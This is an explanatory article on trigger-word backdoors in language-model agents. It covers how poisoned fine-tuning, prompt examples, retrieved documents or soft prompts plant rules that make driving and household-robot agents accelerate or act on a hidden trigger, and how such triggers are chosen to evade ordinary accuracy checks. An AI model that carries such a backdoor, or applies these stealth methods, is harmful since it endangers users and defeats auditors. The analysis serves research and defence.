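# Trigger-word backdoors in language-model agents

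## What a trigger-word backdoor is and how it is measured

A trigger-word backdoor is a rule that someone has trained into a language model. When a chosen word or phrase appears in its input, the model gives an output that an attacker picked in advance, and on other input it behaves normally. Researchers first built similar backdoors into image classifiers in 2017 and into text classifiers over the next three years. Since 2024 they have also built them into agents, which are language models whose output a machine carries out as actions, such as a driving manoeuvre, a robot's plan or a call to a software tool.

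In an invented example, a driving model receives a description of the road in words and answers with one manoeuvre, such as slowing down, changing lane or accelerating. Someone has trained it to answer "accelerate" whenever the description contains the words "copper lantern", whatever is in front of the car. The phrase is the trigger and the acceleration is the payload. Without the phrase, the model brakes for a stationary lorry as it should. Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, planted similar rules in models that drove in simulation.

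### How the rule gets into the weights

A language model takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. What comes out depends on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets. Pre-training sets them on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training of that existing model on examples of a particular task, each a prompt $x$ paired with the output $y$ that the model should learn to give. It adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise

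$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is the log-probability of each token of the paired output, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

The training loss does not measure whether an example's output is a good one, so if some examples pair the trigger with the payload (the poisoned examples), the model learns them the same way as the rest. In *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) write the backdoored training loss as the sum of two terms, one for ordinary examples and one for poisoned ones. A model whose weights make both terms small does the ordinary job on ordinary prompts and gives the attacker's output on triggered ones.

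Fine-tuning doesn't have to change all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only two thin matrices beside it, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes $h = W_0x + BAx$. A 4,096-by-4,096 $W_0$ holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, LoRA cut the file needed for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Adding $BA$ to $W_0$ after training leaves a single matrix, so the finished model runs exactly like a fully fine-tuned one. Jiao and colleagues used LoRA to plant their rule in LLaMA2, an open model from Meta, and used OpenAI's and Google's own fine-tuning services for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2.

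An agent runs a model like this in a loop. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents!*, write one turn of it as

$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q, ta_{<i}, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i).$$

Given the user's request $q$ and everything that has happened so far, the model writes its reasoning and an action (together $ta_i$). The environment $O$ carries out the action and returns an observation $o_i$, which is added to the prompt for the next turn. For the driving model, the observation is the next description of the road.

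### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Two better-known attacks also work through words in a prompt. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process, such as a web page containing an instruction to forward the user's mail. In jailbreaking, a user phrases a request so that the model answers it despite being trained to refuse. Both attacks work on a model that nobody has tampered with, so the attacker has to find text that already has the effect they want, either by writing a persuasive instruction or by searching for an odd string that happens to work.

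A trigger need not read as an instruction, and "copper lantern" does not. The phrase is linked to the manoeuvre only in the weights of one particular model, so it should change nothing in a clean model (one trained for the same task without poisoned examples). Running suspicious text through a clean model is therefore a rough test for a backdoor. If the text misleads the clean model too, the cause is the text itself, whereas if only the suspect model goes wrong, the likely cause is its training.

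The US standards institute, NIST (2025), makes the same distinction. It defines poisoning as an attack during the training stage and classifies backdoors as a form of it, while Vassilev's slides for the institute place prompt injection and jailbreaking at the prompt. Zhao and colleagues use "backdoor" more broadly, to include some attacks with no fine-tuning, in which the malicious rule is in the prompt's instructions or worked examples. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, call one such attack a "prompt Trojan" and treat it separately. The separation is useful because a rule in a prompt can be removed by deleting the prompt.

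### Planting the rule and delivering the trigger

An attacker needs access twice, and the two kinds of access can be very different in difficulty.

To plant the rule, an attacker needs access to the training data or to the model. Raghuram and colleagues describe a weak attacker, a single dishonest worker in the crowd that a company hires to write training examples, who could supply the 1% of poisoned examples that earlier work had found sufficient. Strong attackers include an insider or the training company itself. Jiao and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes a model for driving or household robots, uploads it to a public site such as Hugging Face, and relies on its good scores to attract users. The attacker's access limits the poison rate, which is the share of poisoned examples in the training set. The crowd worker must keep it tiny, while the uploader controls the whole training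 set and can raise it until the model's ordinary performance suffers too much.

The trigger also has to reach the input at a moment when it can do harm. For a trigger word in a driving prompt, Jiao and colleagues assume that the attacker can break into the running system and alter the prompt. This is a strong assumption, since someone with that much control over a moving car might not need a backdoor. They also tried two methods that require less access. One plants the word in a database from which the agent retrieves past experience, and the other uses a physical scene, such as a bin at the roadside, as the trigger instead of a word.

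Yang, Bi and colleagues describe an easier method, which is to let ordinary users trigger the backdoor. If the trigger is "sneakers" and the agent does people's shopping, every customer who asks for sneakers sets off the payload without knowing it exists. Raghuram and colleagues likewise note that an attacker who relies on accidental triggering should prefer short, common phrases. An attacker who plans to type the trigger personally wants a phrase that nobody else will use.

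### The three aims

Jiao and colleagues state what the attacker is after as three minimisation problems. Write $M_{\theta'}$ for the backdoored model, $M_{\theta_0}$ for a clean one, $q$ for a prompt, $q+t$ for the same prompt with the trigger in it, and $r^*$ for the payload. $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, a number that grows as two outputs move apart, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts. Leaving out the worked examples that they include in each prompt, the aims are:

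1. Produce the payload when the trigger is present: $\min_{\theta',t} \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(M_{\theta'}(q+t),\, r^*)]$.
2. Match a clean model when it is absent: $\min_{\theta',t} \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(M_{\theta'}(q),\, M_{\theta_0}(q))]$.
3. Choose a trigger that leaves a clean model's answers unchanged: $\min_{t} \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(M_{\theta_0}(q+t),\, M_{\theta_0}(q))]$.

The third line concerns only the choice of trigger words, so it does not include the backdoored weights $\theta'$. "Speed up now" would make a poor trigger for the driving model because a clean model might speed up too. The phrase would then be an ordinary bad instruction that anyone could spot.

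The second aim, matching a clean model on ordinary examples, hides the backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes how a user usually checks a model from outside, by measuring its accuracy on held-out examples and accepting it if the accuracy reaches some threshold. A backdoored model can pass this check because the held-out examples are ordinary ones. NIST notes that standard performance metrics usually reveal cruder poisoning, which damages a model's overall performance.

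A longer test of the same sort barely helps. If the trigger phrase appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, the tester sees only one mistake among those that every model makes. Guessing the phrase is also impractical. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) mostly uses a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 2.4 billion two-token sequences and more than 100 trillion three-token sequences. Auditors looking for an unknown trigger therefore look for some signal in the model to guide the search.

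### Computing the measures

Three numbers measure how well a backdoor meets the aims. Suppose a tester has 100 road descriptions in which accelerating is always the wrong choice. The tester gives them to the agent unchanged, then with the trigger "copper lantern" added, then with a similar phrase, such as "copper lamp", added instead. The counts below are invented.

| Model | Triggered prompts: accelerates | Ordinary prompts: correct manoeuvre | Ordinary prompts: accelerates | Near-miss prompts: accelerates |
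|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 3 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Backdoored model | 96 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Stuck model | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the payload appears, is 96% for the backdoored model. Clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly, is 93%. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the true trigger on which the payload appears. It depends on the inputs, and is 3% on ordinary prompts and 41% on near misses.

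ASR means little on its own. The stuck model accelerates no matter what, so it scores 100% despite having no backdoor in any useful sense. Its clean accuracy reveals the problem. The baseline for clean accuracy is the clean model's score, not 100%. Khilar's models answer about 88% of quiz questions correctly, so if they still score 88% with a backdoor, an owner would notice no loss of accuracy.

ASR needs the same comparison with a clean model. The clean model in the table accelerates on 3 of the triggered prompts by mistake, so the planted rule accounts for about 93 points of the 96. The correction is usually small. Raghuram and colleagues report an ASR of 99.2% on film-review sentences for a poisoned model, against 9.9% for one fine-tuned without poisoning. But it can be most of the effect when the trigger is a writing style or a sentence structure. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied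 such attacks in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* and found that the trigger was not the main source of the high ASR, since rewriting a sentence in another style can mislead even a clean model. They proposed reporting the difference in ASR between the poisoned and the clean model, and there seems to be no good reason not to.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced the false trigger rate, which they called the "false triggered rate", in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, after looking at backdoors triggered by a whole sentence. They trained Google's language model BERT to rate film reviews, with a long remark about seeing the film at a cinema with friends as the trigger. The attack did very well on the standard measures, with an ASR of 96% and a clean accuracy of 93.41%, against 93.46% for the clean model. Then they inserted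 three shortened versions of the remark, similar to what people write in real reviews. The payload appeared on 94%, 93% and 40% of inputs, against about 6% for the clean model.

Clean accuracy missed this entirely because it is an average over ordinary inputs, and too few of those are close to the trigger to affect it. Not every backdoor responds to near misses so often. When Raghuram and colleagues kept one word of a three-word trigger, ASR fell from 99% to 21%. A false trigger rate therefore has to be reported with a description of the inputs used to measure it, and near misses have to be tested separately.

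Tests on ordinary inputs also need to be large, because the rates of interest are small. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), Zhang and Pei planted backdoors in tool-using agents and ran 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general-purpose ones for each configuration. ASR was above 94% throughout. The false trigger rate on the general-purpose queries was around 1% for one-word triggers and at most 0.3% for two-word triggers. A rate of 0.3% is 15 misfires in 5,000 queries, and a test of 100 prompts would most likely have shown none. At that rate, an agent that handled a million such requests would still misfire about 3,000 times.

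### From stickers on stop signs to rare words

The first experiments used images. Gu and colleagues trained a network to recognise US traffic signs and poisoned its training data so that it labelled a stop sign with a small sticker as a speed limit sign. This worked on 90% to 94% of stop signs, depending on the sticker. Average accuracy on unaltered signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for the clean network. They then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and the network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. Also in 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, made a face-recognition system identify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as a person chosen by the attacker. They compared the glasses to the secret password of a traditional software backdoor. The attack required no knowledge of the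 model or access to the rest of its training data, and about 50 poisoned examples among some 600,000 gave an ASR above 90%.

Backdoor attacks on text models followed. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, inserted a fixed, harmless sentence into negative film reviews and relabelled them as positive; a poison rate of 1% gave an ASR of about 95%. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, popularised the single rare word as a trigger, using meaningless two-letter strings. They avoided common words because these would set off the payload on unrelated text and reveal the attack. A victim who fine-tuned the model further would also overwrite a rule tied to a common word, whereas further training hardly changes the weights for a word that almost never occurs. On film-review sentences, their poisoned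 models labelled 100% of triggered negative sentences as positive in most settings, against 4.2% for the clean model, with accuracy on clean text near 92% or 93% for both. *BadNL* (2020) also measured success on triggered samples and normal behaviour on clean ones, with a clean model for reference.

### When the output is an action

When triggered, a backdoored classifier mislabels a review. In an agent, triggered outputs become "executable actions" (*AGENTQ*, 2026), so the damage depends on what those actions do. The same definitions apply to agents, but the agent's loop complicates them.

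The trigger can now come from the environment, because the model's input in the loop formula includes every past observation $o_{<i}$. A word in a search result or a retrieved document can activate the backdoor just as a word from the user can. This considerably widens the attacker's second kind of access, since far more people can put text on a web page than can edit a prompt.

The payload can also be an intermediate step in the task. Yang, Bi and colleagues describe an agent that always calls a particular translation service chosen by the attacker and still returns a correct translation. Anyone who scores only the final answer would record the task as a success, even with the trigger present. A definition of ASR for an agent therefore has to specify which action counts as the payload and where in the run to look for it.

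*BackdoorAgent* (2026) models an agent's plans, retrieved memories and tool results as material that goes back into the context for later steps, so one corrupted step can affect later ones even when the trigger is no longer present. Each step is also another chance for the backdoor to fire by mistake. If each step had an independent 0.3% chance of a false trigger, a 20-step task would have about a 6% chance of at least one.

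## A driving model that obeys a planted phrase

The car that accelerates at "copper lantern" is an invented example, but Jiao and colleagues ran a very similar experiment. They presented their work, BALD (backdoor attacks against LLM-enabled decision-making systems), at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. In their simplest attack, word injection, a rare phrase in the prompt makes a driving model choose the wrong manoeuvre. The attack worked on every triggered prompt in both driving tests, with all three language models they tried.

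### Two driving tests and a household

HighwayEnv is a simple traffic simulator. Jiao and colleagues used a template to turn its state into text. The prompt gives the time to collision in each of two lanes, which is the number of seconds before the car would hit something. The model has to compare the two numbers and choose the lane with more time. The payload is to choose the wrong lane. The test set has 124 of these descriptions.

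The second test uses nuScenes, a collection of street scenes recorded by real cars. OpenAI's GPT-4 described each scene and chose one of five manoeuvres: change lane left, change lane right, carry on, accelerate or slow down. Its choices served as the correct answers, so clean accuracy here measures agreement with GPT-4. Three people checked ten of the scenes, and GPT-4 matched their majority on about nine. According to the appendix, the test set has 50 scenes. In the published examples, the payload is to accelerate.

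The third setting, VirtualHome, simulates a household and has only ten tasks. The model writes a short program of actions, such as walking to the kitchen and opening a cabinet, and the simulator runs it. An attack counts as successful if the planted goal is met (a knife ends up on the bed), whatever else the robot does.

The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2. Without fine-tuning, they chose the correct lane in HighwayEnv 42% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. After clean fine-tuning, they scored 99% or 100%. The attack depends on this gap, because an owner who could use a general model as it is would have no reason to fine-tune one or download one that someone else had fine-tuned.

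### Choosing the phrase before any training

The attacker needs a phrase and a set of weights that work well together. Searching for both at once would require fine-tuning the model again for every candidate phrase, which takes time and, on a commercial service, costs money. Jiao and colleagues therefore choose the phrase first, using only prompts, and then fine-tune the model with that phrase fixed.

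In the first stage, Jiao and colleagues ask a language model for a rare phrase that has little to do with the task and should not affect the answer. Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had already found triggers this way in *BadChain*, where they described the language model as a "one-step optimizer". The model only suggests a phrase, however, and Jiao and colleagues test it before accepting it. They put the phrase into worked examples in the prompt, then check that the model picks up the link to the payload and that the phrase does not change a clean model's answers. If the phrase fails, they ask for another.

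The phrase "in arcane parlance" appears in both *BadChain* and BALD's driving and household prompts. A trigger phrase that a popular model readily suggests may be easy to discover, since an auditor can ask the same models for rare phrases and test them.

The first stage relies on an approximation. Picking up a pattern from worked examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. Jiao and colleagues treat it as a cheap stand-in for fine-tuning, and cite Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, for the theory. That argument concerns attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens. Let $X$ hold the vectors for the tokens of the question, $x'_i$ the vectors for the tokens of the worked examples (together $X'$), and $z$ the vector for the token that the model is processing. $W_K$ and $W_V$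 are two of the layer's weight matrices. In a simplified attention layer,

$$W_V[X';X]\,(W_K[X';X])^\top z = \Big(W_VX(W_KX)^\top + \sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^\top\Big)z.$$

The first term in the large brackets is what the layer would apply to $z$ with no worked examples. Each example token adds a matrix built from two vectors. Gradient descent, the usual training method, also changes a simple layer's weights by adding matrices of this kind. So the examples act on $z$ as though they had changed the weights a little.

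The simplification drops the softmax, a normalising step that ordinary language models use, so the likeness may not hold for those models. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared the two processes in real pretrained models. The order of the examples affected them differently, and they shifted the models' output probabilities in different ways. The paper concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis. *Learning without training* (2025) still describes it as a prominent hypothesis, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

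BALD requires only that phrases that work in a prompt still work after fine-tuning, which is a much weaker condition than equivalence. The phrase must also leave a clean model's behavior unchanged, but anyone can test that directly on a clean model, without relying on the approximation. The approximation matters only for predicting whether fine-tuning will implant the backdoor, and the choice of phrase may not matter much there. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), a study of backdoors in multi-turn chat, swapped its trigger for two other words, "innate" and "recessive", and ASR stayed high in all four models. The first stage therefore probably does more to hide the backdoor than to make it work.

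Later attacks automate more of the process. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) uses a language-model agent to choose the trigger, write the poisoned examples and fine-tune the model. An attack on household robots learns its trigger words during training.

### Training in a reason as well as an action

In the second stage, Jiao and colleagues add the fixed phrase to a small share of the training prompts, pair those prompts with the wrong manoeuvre, and fine-tune on the mixture. Because these models write out their reasoning before they answer, each poisoned example also includes reasoning in which the phrase is a rule of the road that makes the wrong manoeuvre correct.

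The reasoning should help because each token depends on those before it. A model that has just written that the right lane leaves three more seconds is unlikely to finish with "left lane". Reasoning that ends in the payload avoids this contradiction.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in newer agents. They planted backdoors in coding agents built on two sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model family from Alibaba, then repeated the training without the reasoning that acknowledges the trigger. On unfamiliar code repositories, ASR fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger one. The larger model still gave the payload on 60.9% of triggered tasks like those in its training data. These agents therefore needed the reasoning to apply the rule in new situations. BALD's test prompts closely resemble its training prompts,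 so its models may have needed the reasoning less.

The planted reasoning can expose the attack. In BALD's published outputs, the model's explanation of its decision includes the planted phrase, so an investigator who reads the log after a crash would find the trigger there.

### How much 100% means

The table gives Jiao and colleagues' results for word injection, along with those for *BadChain* on the same driving tasks. All figures are percentages.

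| Model and test | Clean model: clean accuracy | Word injection: clean accuracy | Word injection: ASR | *BadChain*: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HighwayEnv | 100.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 12.9 |
| LLaMA2, HighwayEnv | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 48.4 |
| PaLM2, HighwayEnv | 99.2 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-3.5, nuScenes | 72.0 | 74.0 | 100.0 | 22.0 |
| LLaMA2, nuScenes | 70.0 | 74.0 | 100.0 | 26.0 |
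| PaLM2, nuScenes | 74.0 | 72.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 |

An ASR of 100% on nuScenes is 50 successes in 50 attempts, which does not establish that the phrase always works. If the true rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 straight successes is $p^{50}$. A 95% confidence interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so its lower bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 2.5%:

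$$p^{50} = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.929.$$

The result is therefore compatible with the phrase failing about one time in 14. The 124 successes in HighwayEnv raise the lower bound on the success rate to about 97%. A perfect score on the ten household tasks would give a lower bound of only 69%. For a defender, a backdoor that works 93% of the time is still about as alarming as one that always works.

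The sample size matters more for the claim that the backdoor does not impair ordinary driving. Each nuScenes scene is worth two percentage points, so GPT-3.5's apparent improvement from 72% to 74% amounts to one scene. A score of 36 out of 50 has a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 83%, so the test could easily miss a real loss of five points. HighwayEnv provides better evidence. The largest drop there was PaLM2's, from 123 correct answers to 120. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets are small and attribute this to the lack of large public datasets for this kind of text-based driving.

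### Does the phrase disturb a clean model?

To check that the phrase does nothing on its own, Jiao and colleagues define the benign distinguishability rate, or BDR. It is the change in a clean model's accuracy when the trigger is added:

$$\text{BDR} = \text{Acc}\big(M_{\theta_0}(q+t)\big) - \text{Acc}\big(M_{\theta_0}(q)\big).$$

A negative BDR means that the phrase lowered accuracy by that many points. For the three clean fine-tuned models, BDR was −1.6, 0 and −0.8 points on HighwayEnv, a change of at most two descriptions. On nuScenes, it was −2 for GPT-3.5, +4 for LLaMA2 and −8 for PaLM2.

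Jiao and colleagues write that a lower BDR is better, but the ideal is zero. PaLM2's −8 is the lowest figure in its column and the worst result for the attacker, because the phrase appears to have lowered a clean model's score from 74% to 66%. But 8 points is a net change of four scenes. If exactly four scenes changed between right and wrong, and each change was equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. The result is therefore equally weak evidence that the phrase has an effect and that it is harmless.

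BDR can also miss an effect completely. If the phrase turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, BDR is zero. Because BDR counts only accuracy, it also does not show whether the new mistakes are the payload. Measuring the payload directly in a clean model, with and without the trigger, avoids both problems. *BadEngram* (2026) did this for a backdoor that makes a Qwen3.8 chat model comply with harmful requests, using a three-word trigger chosen from a fixed pool before training. Of 115 requests, the clean model complied with three (2.6%) without the phrase and nine (7.8%) with it. The backdoored model complied with 67.0% when the phrase was present and none when it was absent. The planted rule therefore accounts for most of the 67%, though the phrase itself may contribute a little.

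### The same trick without any training

*BadChain* plants its rule only in the prompt. The attacker adds the trigger and an extra reasoning step to some of the worked examples, changes their answers to match, and puts the trigger in the user's question. On arithmetic problems, the extra step multiplies the correct answer by 2.1. Across six sets of reasoning problems, Xiang and colleagues report an average ASR of 76.6% on Llama2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.1% on PaLM2 and 97.0% on GPT-4. Without the extra step, ASR never exceeded 18.3%. When they asked GPT-4 to explain the trigger phrase, it described the phrase as calling for a particular operation on the result if the examples included the extra step, and as having no significant role if they didn't.

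A rule that exists only in the prompt can be fragile. On one set of school-level maths problems, an odd string of symbols had an attack success rate of 97.0% on GPT-4 when it was at the end of the question, but only 6.0% when it was in the middle. Shuffling all the words in the examples' reasoning nearly eliminated the attack on those problems, but it also cut GPT-4's accuracy on them from 91.2% to 53.5%, which makes it useless as a defence.

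When Jiao and colleagues tried *BadChain* on models already fine-tuned for driving, its ASR ranged from 5.6% to 48.4%. They conclude that fine-tuning makes a model more robust to poisoned examples in the prompt. This seems plausible, since a model trained on many examples of a task has less need to copy one in its prompt. The 48.4% may overstate the attack's effect. It comes from LLaMA2 on the two-lane task, where the model under this attack chose the wrong lane 21% of the time without the trigger. If ASR there counts every wrong-lane choice, ordinary mistakes could account for a good part of it.

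*BadChain*'s attacker never touches the training, so the comparison does not make it a worse attack in general. It suits agents that run on a general model guided by examples. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a 2026 survey, describes a related method, the Contextual Backdoor Attack, in which poisoned prompt examples lead a model to write robot code with a hidden flaw. In the survey's driving example, a car told to stop in front of a bus accelerates if its camera sees a dog.

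### Four examples and two dollars

Jiao and colleagues also varied the poison rate, and found that the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 when the rate was 7.5% or higher. In one case, four poisoned examples alongside 50 ordinary ones were enough, and the fine-tuning cost about $2 at OpenAI's prices. Training on the nuScenes data went through the set ten times, so each poisoned example appeared ten times.

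This is a tiny number in absolute terms, but 7.5% is a larger share than one dishonest crowd worker could easily supply. The figure comes from test prompts that resemble the training prompts, and it may not carry over to less familiar ones. Syros and colleagues had no success on unfamiliar repositories at any poison rate up to 10%.

A defender who suspects that the trigger is a rare phrase might try deleting unusual words before the model reads them. An outlier-word filter typically scores each word by how much more predictable the text becomes without it, then removes the highest-scoring words.

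Such a filter will probably reduce accuracy. If the trigger is three words long, a filter that removes ten words deletes at least seven harmless ones, and on an ordinary prompt all ten are harmless. In a description of a road, an unusual word may well be the important one. Scoring every word also takes time, which a moving car may not have. The filter might be worth running for an agent that can wait, such as one that files documents overnight.

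Jiao and colleagues tried three training-based defences, all on HighwayEnv. Adding random words to the training data left the attack success rate at 100%. Further fine-tuning on clean examples lowered it to 58%. Training on triggered prompts paired with correct reasoning removed the payload entirely, but the defender must already know the phrase to do this.

### When the phrase arrives in a document

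Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software turns the current description into a vector, compares it with the vectors of stored documents, and adds the closest match to the prompt. In BALD's knowledge-injection attack, the attacker fine-tunes the model to give the payload when the phrase appears in a retrieved example. The attacker then hides the phrase in a stored document, so nobody has to alter the live prompt. The document describes a driving scene accurately and recommends the right manoeuvre, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with it.

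For the payload to appear, the software first has to retrieve the document, so

$$P(\text{payload}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{payload} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

This leaves aside payloads that appear by mistake without the document. In HighwayEnv, the poisoned document described a distinctive scene, with a red Mazda in front of the car with its hazard lights on. ASR was 100% for GPT-3.5, 96.8% for LLaMA2 and 95.2% for PaLM2. For nuScenes, the document described a more ordinary scene, a grey bin in the road, and ASR fell to 35.5%. The model accelerated every time the software did retrieve the document.

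All three models scored 35.5%, which is 11 of the 31 triggered scenes in this test. According to the appendix, the same separate retrieval program chose the documents for every model, so each driving model received the poisoned text in the same number of cases. The conditional 100% therefore rests on 11 cases per model, and its lower bound, calculated as before, is about 72%.

The 35.5% figure would probably change in a real system. The database held only 28 documents, three of them poisoned, and a larger one would contain more ordinary documents that could match a scene more closely than the poisoned ones do. An attacker could make retrieval more reliable by describing a stranger scene, as in HighwayEnv. But strange scenes seldom occur unless someone stages them, so the attack would have fewer opportunities to work.

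PaLM2 mostly went back to driving properly when it retrieved two ordinary examples along with the poisoned one, but GPT-3.5 still produced the payload nearly 100% of the time with ten ordinary examples.

### A bin instead of a phrase

BALD's third attack uses a scene, rather than a phrase, as the trigger. The model accelerates when the scene description includes a grey bin in its path. This rule was much harder to teach. The attack success rate ranged from 36% to 100% across the models and driving tests. The false trigger rate on near misses, such as a blue bin or a grey mailbox in the nuScenes version, ranged from 2% to 42%.

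In an experiment with GPT-3.5 on nuScenes, a basic version of the attack that used only simple examples of the target scene had an ASR of 94%, but its false trigger rate on near misses was 96%. The model had learned to accelerate at almost any similar object. When Jiao and colleagues rewrote the examples and added near misses with correct answers, the false trigger rate dropped to 10%, but ASR fell to 18%. Giving the two kinds of example visibly different styles of reasoning brought ASR back up to 78%, with a false trigger rate of 12%.

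Rare words mostly avoid this problem because ordinary road descriptions contain nothing like them. But Jiao and colleagues tested near matches only for the scene trigger, so their results don't show whether "in antique parlance" would also have sent the car into the wrong lane.

### Who could use it, and on what

Word injection is the only one of the three attacks that requires breaking into the running system, which Jiao and colleagues call "relatively hard to achieve". An attacker who manages it in HighwayEnv can swap the two times to collision, and even a clean model will then choose the dangerous lane. The planted phrase helps the attacker only in narrower cases, such as when they can insert words but not change the numbers, or when another program checks the numbers against the sensors. The 100% result is therefore better evidence of how easily a model learns such a rule than of danger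 on the road. The retrieval attack is the more realistic threat, though its success depends heavily on the database.

The tests also score one decision at a time. A real car decides again moments later, perhaps after the phrase is gone, and may have emergency brakes that work independently of the language model. *BEAT* (2025), which uses objects as triggers for household agents with vision, similarly criticizes earlier work, including BALD, because most of it corrupts only single-turn outputs.

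The tested models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2, date from 2022 and 2023 and are several generations behind current ones. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. The 2026 survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* still describes BALD using its results on GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2. In March 2026, Jiao and colleagues' public code page still listed the HighwayEnv and VirtualHome data and evaluations as yet to be added, so outsiders could rerun at most the nuScenes part.

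*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest later result for driving. Its models answer questions about camera images, and one of its triggers was a change in the language of the question, for example from English to Chinese. Without a visual trigger, this change gave an average ASR of 85% in the smaller model and 95% in the larger one, and 100% in both at a poison rate of 10%. This suggests that BALD's success wasn't limited to its phrase or its models. But it is a loose replication, because these models answer questions instead of choosing manoeuvres, and at 235 million and 769 million parameters they are far smaller than LLaMA2. Every reported ASR is a multiple of 5%, which suggests only 20 triggered test questions. With that few, a 100% ASR would have a lower confidence bound of about 83%.

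## A household robot with up to twenty learned trigger words

Jiao and colleagues asked a language model to suggest their trigger phrase, whereas a group at Binghamton University learned its trigger words through training. The group's *Robo-Troj* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor for language models that write plans for household robots. The group later extended the work, renamed it MuTRAP and presented it at the robotics conference IROS in 2026. One model can hold many of these triggers, up to twenty in the group's tests, and the attack leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

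### A backdoor in 64 vectors

In this setting, many robots share one large language model on a central server. A general model writes poor household plans, so each robot's supplier adapts it with a soft prompt. A language model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a block of extra vectors placed before the vectors for the user's words. Training adjusts these extra vectors, but not the model itself, until the model gives good plans. The extra vectors don't have to match any word in the vocabulary, so people can't read them as text.

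Al Nahian and colleagues used a soft prompt of 64 vectors. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2, each vector has 4,096 numbers, for a total of 262,144, or about 0.004% of the model's size. The backdoor is in those numbers and the model's own weights are unchanged, so the server's owner would find no difference if they compared the weights with the original. Deleting the soft prompt removes the backdoor, but it also removes what the robot has learned about housework.

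The attacker either supplies poisoned training data or runs the tuning service. After that, they only need to get a trigger into the robot's instructions. As with BALD's word injection, the trigger is useful mainly where someone would notice or block a plainly harmful instruction. One odd word after an instruction to serve an apple looks like a typing error.

### Learning which words to use

The model takes the name of a task, such as "read book", and outputs a list of actions for the VirtualHome simulator. The trigger goes after the task name. In the main experiments it is two tokens long, so there are again billions of possible triggers.

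MuTRAP doesn't try them one by one. For each of the two positions it keeps a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training shifts the probability towards tokens that help to produce the payload. Call this table of probabilities $\pi$. Let $M_P$ be the frozen model with soft prompt $P$, $q$ a task name, $t$ a trigger drawn from $\pi$, and $r^*$ the payload. The first objective is

$$\min_{P,\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{q,\,t\sim\pi}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_P(q+t),\, r^*)\big].$$

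The training objective has a single term, which measures the gap between the model's plan and the payload when the trigger is present. Training reduces this gap by changing the soft prompt and the trigger probabilities together.

Drawing a token at random gets in the way of this. Gradient descent needs to know how the loss would change if a probability rose slightly, but a slight rise usually leaves the same token as the winner, so the loss doesn't change at all. The standard way round this is the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the single winner with a set of weights over all the tokens:

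$$w_i = \frac{\exp[(\log \pi_i + g_i)/T]}{\sum_j \exp[(\log \pi_j + g_j)/T]}.$$

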